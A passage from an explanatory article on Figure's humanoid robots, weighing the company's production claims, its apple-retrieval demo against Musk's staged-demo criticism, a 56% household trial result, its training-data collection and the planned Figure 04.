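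The number of robots Figure has built is a poor measure of its factory work. In November the company announced that it had made its 1,000th Figure 03, and Adcock said there were "well over a thousand" robots on Figure's own campus. Most are therefore probably collecting data, undergoing tests or working for Figure itself, not for customers.

### Apples, homes and Figure 04

Musk told a summit on 18 November that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved its table. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple, then found it again after a person moved the table. Adcock said the robot acted on its own and had not trained for the task.

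The clip shows that the robot was not just replaying a recorded movement. It doesn't show how many takes Figure needed, and an apple is easy to grasp because a hand that closes a centimetre off centre will usually still hold it. In October, Musk promised that within a month or two he would release a video of Optimus doing tasks without preset movements. Tesla had not released it by 6 December.

Figure has published a better test of its robots in unfamiliar places, though not in a factory. In September it reported that a robot running Helix 2.5, a version of its control software, completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 homes where it had not trained. It failed or stalled in the rest. With that many trials, chance alone would shift the result by only about five percentage points either way. Unlike most of the companies' factory results, this one includes the number of attempts.

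Figure's answer is to collect far more data, mainly from people. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports the company's claim that it takes in 81 minutes of training data every second from video uploaded around the world. At that rate, five hours of uploads would match all the human-hand video the T-Rex team used. But T-Rex did best when the team combined such video with touch recordings from a robot, which are much slower to collect.

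Figure says it has finished designing its next robot, Figure 04, but has not said when it will show it. The company also has a new hand that it says contains more actuators than an entire robot and tracks the position of its fingertips to within millimetres. That accuracy is too coarse for the phone connector, so the robot would still have to find the socket by touch.
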